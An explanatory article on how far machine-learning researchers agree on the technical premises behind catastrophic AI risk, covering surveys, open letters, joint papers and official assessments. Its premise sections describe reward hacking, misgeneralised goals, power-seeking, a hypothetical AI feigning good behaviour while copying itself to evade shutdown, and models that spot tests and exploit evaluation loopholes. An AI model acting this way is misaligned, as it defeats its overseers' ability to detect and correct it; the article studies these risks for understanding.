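# How far machine-learning researchers agree on the technical arguments for catastrophic AI risk

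## What it means to agree on a risk and on the argument for it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) is based on it. Many machine-learning researchers have said in public statements and surveys that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some say this could include human extinction. Others think the worry is exaggerated.

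Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, but sources define "very large" differently. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

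Whatever the threshold, the claim that AI poses such a risk, or that the risk deserves priority, is a conclusion, and the separate technical claims that lead to it are its premises. If most researchers put the risk at 5% or more, they partly agree on the conclusion, but they may have reached it from quite different premises or from only a general unease.

### Who the "AI experts" are

Most of the evidence comes from authors who publish in the main machine-learning conferences and journals. Some industry researchers are among them, since companies publish at the same venues. AI safety specialists, a much smaller group, study how advanced systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. All three groups appear in headlines as "AI experts".

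*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has the largest sample of authors. It reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a survey run by the research project AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. All had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year, which is good evidence that they know machine learning, but only 10.3% reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues find that figure reassuring because it suggests that people with an ideological stake did not dominate the sample. It also means that most respondents were judging arguments they had not studied closely.

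Specialists have studied the arguments, but many chose the work because the arguments had already convinced them. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected for being concerned about them". Hadshar (2023) interviewed six AI researchers for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, all of whom worked on existential risk and none of whom was a sceptic. Specialist samples also tend to be small. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, invited 515 people chosen for their expertise, and 53 took part.

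Other samples mix several groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Only 107 of its 170 respondents gave computer science as their home discipline; 20 were philosophers and 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed mostly conference authors, along with doctoral students, personal contacts and the fellows of a safety programme. The mix matters a good deal because the groups can hold very different views. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, Field's safety researchers averaged 1.6 and the industry respondents 3.6.

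People who answer a survey may hold different opinions from those who ignore it, and the resulting distortion is called non-response bias. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tried to limit it by leaving the topic out of its invitations to conference authors, 6.2% of whom took part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to participate as the average person contacted. This gap probably distorted the results little, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority hardly affected answers about extremely bad outcomes.

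### The loss-of-control argument in six premises

Much of the technical debate is about loss of control, in which people build AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and then cannot stop them. The argument for this risk has six premises.

1. People will be able to build very capable AI.
2. Such AI will plan towards goals.
3. Training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intended.
4. Wrong goals will lead it to seek power.
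5. People will not detect and correct this in time.
6. The result will be catastrophic.

The form comes from Carlsmith, who asked how likely each of six claims was, given the ones before it. He divided the argument slightly differently. He included planning in his definition of the systems at issue, and his second premise was that there would be strong incentives to build them. He also separated power-seeking that does over a trillion dollars of damage (his fourth premise) from its growing to disempower nearly everyone (his fifth). Hadshar uses four steps.

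For **premise 1**, on capability, Carlsmith required systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. One example would be a system that ran a drug company's research better than the company's scientists. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Grace and colleagues described it to their respondents as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. None of the six premises requires an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith emphasized it less than some earlier writers had. It matters mainly to premise 5, because it would shorten the time people have to react.

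**Premise 2** involves planning, which is easiest to see in human behaviour. Someone who wants to be in New York on Friday buys a ticket, checks the departure time and packs the night before. Translating a document seems to need no such planning, and one way to reject the premise is to expect an economy that runs on specialised tools. The argument also requires more than planning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the game. The systems that worried Carlsmith would be able to predict what more computing power could do for them, and what would happen if they stopped people from turning them off.

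**Premise 3** is about misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. A system can fail without being misaligned. In Carlsmith's example, a system that loses money on the stock market because it misjudges a share price is still trying to do what its designers wanted. One source of misalignment is a badly chosen reward. Hadshar recounts that OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests.

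Thorstad, a critic of the argument, thinks such cases prove little, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He argues that language models understand instructions better than those systems do. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Carlsmith had noted that a system programmed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Two researchers who both accept premise 3 may therefore disagree widely about how wrong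 the goals will be.

**Premise 4** rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of the term. A machine that fetches coffee and a machine that designs bridges both do better if nobody switches them off. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, yet the agents learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps in the arena. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom from correction. Much misaligned behaviour does not involve power-seeking. For example, a grid controller that wrongly cuts off one town during storms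 does harm without trying to keep control of the grid.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often grouped together as instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, the second is that many agents would in fact pursue it, and the third is that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that money is useful to nearly everyone, but few people would rob a bank for it. The loss-of-control argument depends on the third claim, so a researcher who accepts only the first has not yet accepted premise 4.

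**Premise 5** would be true if, for example, a system behaved well for months because open misconduct would get it shut down, and used the time to make so many copies of itself that removing them would require shutting down the internet. Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that the premise is false, because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he worried that competition would lead less careful developers to deploy risky systems, and that the rest would feel pressure to follow.

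Premise 6 is partly a question of values. If AI systems took permanent control of governments and industry but left people alive and comfortable, Carlsmith would very probably call that an existential catastrophe. It would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, because nobody would have died. Some philosophers hold that even a future without humans need not be a catastrophe. Thorstad mentions the view that our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

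### Other routes to the same conclusion

A researcher can reject premise 4 and still expect a catastrophe. The clearest alternative is misuse, such as a terrorist group asking an AI system to help design a virus and the system doing exactly what the group wants. Another is racing between developers, in which firms or states skip safety tests to keep up with rivals and an unreliable system ends up running a power grid or a missile-warning network. Racing also makes premise 5 more likely, so it can count both as a separate pathway and as support for that premise. A third alternative is gradual loss of influence, in which people hand over jobs and decisions until they have little leverage left, without any machine seizing control. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about eleven scenarios, including one of this kind in which near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically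 powerless. Hadshar adds harm from the interaction of many AI systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much smaller event than its 10% catastrophe, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The panel most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. None of these requires an AI system that seeks power. In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" on the AI Impacts blog. Two readers persuaded by different arguments on that list could report the same worry.

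### Equal estimates, different reasons

Three hypothetical researchers, A, B and C, each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. B thinks developers will keep control of their systems and bases the estimate on misuse alone. A and C base theirs only on the six premises. They give each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold, so they can multiply the probabilities together.

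| Premise | Researcher A | Researcher C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI is feasible | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2. It plans towards goals | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3. Training does not reliably give the intended goals | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4. Wrong goals lead to power-seeking | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5. People do not correct this in time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6. The result is catastrophic | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.050 | 0.052 |

A and C differ by a factor of about two on premises 1, 3 and 5. Anyone who asked A, B and C only for an overall probability would find near-perfect agreement, but a little new evidence could end it. If everyone became certain that very capable AI was feasible, A's estimate would double to 10% while C's would barely change. If a better training method persuaded A and C to lower premise 3 to 0.1, A's estimate would drop to 1% and C's to 2%, while B's would stay at 5%. A question whose answer would change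 someone's view of the conclusion is called a crux, so feasibility is a crux for A but hardly matters to C.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities has problems of its own, several of which Carlsmith listed. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. They may also avoid high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises, but 73% with three. The product is also a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if a premise were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that the format leads readers to ask whether some particular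 system will disempower humanity, when they should also ask how the world gets to a point where no developer deploys a system that would.

Majorities on single premises can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose three more invented researchers, D, E and F, consider only premises 3, 4 and 5. D trusts training to instil the intended goals and so rejects premise 3, E rejects premise 4, and F rejects premise 5. Each accepts the other two, so every premise has a two-thirds majority but nobody accepts all three. With all six premises, support for each has to exceed five-sixths before the percentages alone guarantee that at least one person accepts them all. Real surveys also face this difficulty. Grace and colleagues kept theirs short by putting most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the percentages for two premises may come from different people, and readers can't work out from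 them how many people accept both.

### From the conclusion to the premises

Open letters show little about whether researchers agree on the argument, since a signature usually commits the signer to a conclusion and to little of the reasoning. Joint papers and official assessments set out arguments, but a co-author may not accept every step. Large surveys measure the conclusion across hundreds or thousands of people, mostly as a single probability, and some include questions about particular premises, such as whether future systems will act to gain power. In interviews, researchers can hear the argument step by step and say where they stop agreeing. The most direct test comes from specialists who assigned a probability to every premise, as Carlsmith did in reaching his own estimate of about 5% (later above 10%), but they are few, and most were already close to the subject. Public disputes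 between leading researchers involve even fewer people, but the opponents sometimes name the premise they disagree about.

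## Open letters and public statements: what the signers put their names to

Machine-learning researchers signed four prominent statements about advanced AI between March 2023 and July 2026. The earliest was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

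Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The signers want a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

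*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, and its signers all work for companies that develop AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

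| Statement | Signers | Request | Premises in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in a later count; academics, executives and the public | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Premise 1 in part (AI is becoming "human-competitive"); premise 5 in part (nobody can "reliably control" it) |
| Center for AI Safety statement, 30 May 2023 | More than 350 at release; AI researchers, engineers and executives, with academics from other fields | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | None; only the outcome, extinction |
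| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 22 October 2025 | 134,015 in a later count; scientists, politicians, religious leaders, artists and the public | Prohibit superintelligence until it has scientific and public backing | Premise 1 in part, as a goal that companies have announced; loss of control and extinction appear in a list of concerns |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day and 1,324 later; employees of AI companies | Build the tools for a coordinated slowdown | Premises 1 and 5 as possibilities: progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to control the systems |

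Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's two statements, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what researchers think. Within days of releasing the pause letter, the institute counted over 1,500 professors among the signers, but they came from every discipline. It also admitted that pranksters had added some people's names without their knowledge. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer of its extinction statement by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning.

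*Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to a sample of people who build advanced AI, though its signers also include a recruiter and an account executive. Andrew Trask, whose calculation Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn. He estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, was glad to see "consensus across labs", but that is hard to infer from 4% of the combined staff. That figure may also understate researchers' support, because many of those employees do no research and people who didn't sign may have been busy or cautious. Support was much stronger at the top, where the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines all signed.

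*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 is not in the table because most of its endorsers are organisations, such as trade unions and religious groups.

### Why leaving out the mechanism attracts signatures

None of the four texts contains premise 2, that very capable AI will plan towards goals, or premise 4, that wrong goals will lead it to seek power. Premise 3, about training failing to instil the intended goals, barely appears. The pause letter lists "aligned" among eight qualities that developers should improve in today's most powerful systems, but does not explain why they might fail to achieve it.

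The letter's footnotes cite works that make very different arguments. To support the claim that AI can pose profound risks, the Future of Life Institute cited Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The same footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models.

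A statement that set out the whole argument would lose signers at every step. If 80% of researchers accepted each of the six premises, and their views on each premise were unrelated to their views on the others, only 26% would accept all six (0.8 to the sixth power). Everyone who had reached the conclusion could sign a sentence containing only that, whatever their reasons. The hypothetical researchers A, B and C from the previous section reached their estimates in different ways, but all three could sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence if the catastrophe they had in mind was extinction.

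Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. In a preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the center added that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A conclusion without supporting arguments is enough for that purpose, but it leaves out how the harm would come about. Roose remarked that researchers who expect large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

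Mowshowitz likewise praised *Pacing the Frontier* because people could sign it "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks". Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, disliked this. He complained, for example, that the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. He suspected that readers would think it referred to recent incidents in which models had broken out of secure environments, while signers could privately mean AI that copies itself, improves itself and eventually displaces humanity. Mowshowitz conceded that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought it right to accept this in order to get the signatures.

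The signers' comments suggest that Soares was right about the ambiguity. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the 70 comments that were on the statement's website on the day of its release. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, came close to the loss-of-control argument. He expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared opposing a rogue system to playing chess against a superintelligence: "You will just lose." Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China the larger threat, because it could push developers into taking terrible risks. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed harm to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside risks to safety.

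They also disagreed about slowing down, the statement's only subject. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw no downside to a collective slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google believed that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also at Google, gave one of the clearest versions of a technical premise when he observed that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, also signed and referred readers to one of his essays.

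The *Statement on Superintelligence* attracted an even wider range of people. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (posted in 2026), collected some of their reasons. Bengio wanted AI that could not harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", which are two separate routes to catastrophe. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising. Signers also interpreted the request differently. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell maintained that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures.

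### What early signers of the pause letter believed

The pause letter is much longer than the other texts, so its signers might have agreed on more. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT to ask about their views. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%). They spoke to 21 signers and offered two online questionnaires to those who had no time for a half-hour interview. Most of those they name were academics, including Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, but they also heard from company executives and a law professor.

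Few of these signers agreed with the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a director of AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the letter to the end. More typically, Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, weighed the letter up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

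The signers all thought companies were developing and releasing AI too fast. They signed mainly to get attention, but they had different audiences in mind. Some wanted to reach developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, believed the letter would give cautious companies "some cover" when competitors were rushing ahead. Others wanted regulators to act, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, trusted regulators more than a thousand signatures. Many hoped to correct the public's picture of AI.

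Almost none of the signers in Struckman and Kupiec's study had much hope of a six-month pause. Some wanted one. Reiner called it "a particularly wise decision", and another respondent struggled to think of a new technology whose adoption would not have gone better with a six-month delay. But more than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but he wanted outsiders to be able to inspect its data and training methods. Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many interviewees wanted a pause. Their questionnaires included five-point ratings of whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but these were meant for the signers they did not interview.

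They also give no figure for how many signers feared extinction, which neither questionnaire mentioned. They report that a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter and that "a few" shared its existential focus. One of the few was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build a technology. *Wired*, as quoted by MIT News, summed up the study by reporting that "relatively few" signers worried about a looming threat to humanity. Other signers could still have worried about a more distant one. Vardi said that doomsday was "not upon us" but declined to say whether it was coming. He was stating a priority, which someone who accepted all six premises could share if they thought the danger was distant.

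The interviews contain better evidence of agreement on a premise, or at least on the doubt behind one. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had tested GPT-4 before its release, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." Struckman and Kupiec found that nearly every interviewee's fears stemmed from this ignorance. Barto came closest to premise 3. He explained that a designer specifies an objective and the system finds the best way of achieving it, but the designer cannot know beforehand what that will be, and it may not be what anyone wanted.

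Beyond that, the signers had different concerns. Most worried about job losses. Vardi expected better phishing emails, and Rosman feared that criminals would clone voices to fake kidnappings or use AI to produce toxic chemicals. Reiner objected to the power of a few companies, and Winfield to the treatment of the workers who moderate online content. These signers therefore shared a weak form of premise 3, that developers neither understand nor fully direct what they build. Not knowing whether a system has goals is a much weaker position than expecting it to have dangerous ones, and most of these signers did not predict extinction.

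The study has serious limitations, several of which Struckman and Kupiec listed themselves. They wrote it for a university course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they described the sample as "exceptionally small" with "unabashed sampling bias". Participation was voluntary, and people with MIT addresses were more likely to be invited. The Future of Life Institute had approached many of the early signers personally, so these signers may differ from the tens of thousands who added their names later. At least one interviewee quoted in the study, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. The study mostly reports opinions as held by "many", "several" or "a few", so readers cannot calculate percentages, let alone apply them to machine-learning researchers in general. It does show that people could sign the pause letter while rejecting most of its contents.

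### Objections and replies

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the pause letter cited. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* published a reply on 31 March 2023. They agreed with a few of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They argued that AI was already causing harm, and that this harm followed from the choices of the companies that deployed it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related complaint in their essay *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

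In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute denied that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage, and said that work on these did not exclude work on future risks. This answers the charge of indifference, but the institute and its critics still disagreed about the cause of the danger. A researcher can attribute the harm to corporate decisions without accepting premises 2 to 4.

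The institute told people who thought human-level AI was hype that it assumed such AI was possible, but that it might be wrong. It also gave them a different reason for concern, which was that malicious people could misuse existing systems. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. The organisers were therefore willing to recruit people who doubted premise 1. When reporters pointed out that some signers had hedged their support, the institute replied that it did not expect everyone to agree "a hundred percent".

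Meta's leaders had not signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by the day of its release. They included Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Roose reported that some sceptics considered the technology too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Hendrycks acknowledged in the press release that AI was already causing harm, but argued that society should prepare for the worst risks before they arrive, which it had failed to do for COVID-19.

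Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suggested that signers employed by the largest companies may want rules that hold back smaller competitors, or may be advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he agreed with the statement and believed that all the signers he knew were sincere. Publicity also poorly explains why some people signed, since 267 of the 1,134 signers on the first day withheld their names. Even if the signers were sincere, that would show only that they held the conclusion, and the comments are better evidence of how they reached it.

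### Company statements on pacing AI in late 2026

Before OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, their leaders had called for ways to slow AI development. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a slowdown was difficult because any laboratory that stopped alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

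On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. The measures address both malicious users and misaligned systems. The training delay may matter more as a precedent than for the time it gains. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to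 three days.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different plan on the same day. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

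Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but disputed the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

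Both companies accepted that safeguards might have to catch up before AI advances further, which is a version of the argument's conclusion. They disagreed about whether to start with a temporary delay at one company or with shared limits, and about how to tell when a model has reached a limit. The second dispute is about how to measure the capability in premise 1. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show what goals a system has or whether it would seek power, so two laboratories could adopt the same limit and still disagree about premises 3 and 4.

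## Joint papers and official assessments: arguments that groups of researchers put in writing

People can sign an open letter without giving their reasons, but people who write a longer paper together have to agree on at least some of the reasons in it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version of the whole loss-of-control argument in a few pages. The journal *Science* published it in May 2024. Most of its 25 authors were computer scientists, including three Turing Award winners. The others included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

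| Premise | Claim in the *Science* paper | How firmly the authors put it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI is feasible | Nothing fundamental stops progress at human level; systems that outperform people in many critical domains may arrive in the 2020s or 2030s | Firm on feasibility, open on timing |
| 2. It plans towards goals | Companies are working on systems that pursue goals and act in the world | Firm, as a fact about companies |
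| 3. Training does not reliably give the intended goals | The reward usually fails to capture the full objective, and training data never cover every situation | Firm on the flaws in training; without research breakthroughs, wrong goals "may" follow |
| 4. Wrong goals lead to power-seeking | Systems could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across servers | A possibility |
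| 5. People do not correct this in time | Computer worms already evade control, and people may be unable to restrain a skilled AI system | A possibility |
| 6. The result is catastrophic | Large-scale loss of life, and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity | A possibility |

The unqualified statements are all in the first three rows. For premises 4 to 6 the authors wrote "could" or "may", which commits them to very little. Two co-authors could approve every sentence and still disagree widely about the risk. If one gave each of these three premises a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, and the other gave each 90%, their estimates for all three together would be 0.1% and 73%.

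A co-author did not need to accept every premise either. Malicious people could give a system harmful goals on purpose, so part of the danger does not depend on premise 3. The paper also warned of a gradual loss of human influence, in which companies and armies stop paying people to check AI decisions because their competitors have stopped. This could happen even if premise 4 were false.

Bengio and colleagues called the text a "short consensus paper" in their abstract, but acknowledged that researchers did not agree on exactly how such risks arise or how to manage them. They were more definite about what to do, asking large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

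### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel representing over 30 countries and international organisations then received a consolidated draft. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content, so no government could insist on a change.

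This process involved people who disagree sharply elsewhere. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, had called the pause letter misleading in a joint essay. Their participation does not show that they accept the report's account of loss of control, because a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer or adviser.

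Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This finding supports premise 5, because people cannot correct what they fail to detect, but it does not establish that a model has goals it would hide.

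According to the first edition, from January 2025, experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control, but differed greatly on how likely one was within the next several years. Some considered it implausible and some likely, while others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) quoted this passage.

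The passage does not explain why they differed. A sceptic might have rejected a premise, or accepted the whole argument but expected the danger to arrive in the 2040s. Those who thought the risk modest still wanted work on it, so people can agree that the problem is a priority even if they disagree about how likely it is.

The 2026 edition also leaves future capabilities open. It says that progress before 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points". The belief it attributes to all of them is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI, which few people would dispute.

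### Agreement on what to study

The Singapore Consensus is narrower because its organisers wanted only a list of research priorities. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. They came from universities, governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and several worked at Chinese institutions. A planning committee had written a draft, which it revised over several rounds of comments to bring out "points of broad consensus".

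The participants endorsed research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. People can want the same research for different reasons. A test that shows whether a model can break into computer networks is useful both to someone worried about criminals and to someone worried that the model itself might escape.

Song and colleagues also avoided the question of whether AI systems have coherent goals, which the loss-of-control argument has to answer. A common definition of alignment is that an AI system's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators intended, but Song and colleagues observed that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Alignment research therefore concentrates on behaviour in practice, and its working definition is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Researchers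 can work together on that whether they doubt premise 2 or are certain of it.

A second meeting took place in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reported "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" and sorted the priorities into seven policy areas. Six concern matters such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety and mental health. The seventh covers both loss of control and the oversight of AI systems that help to develop other AI.

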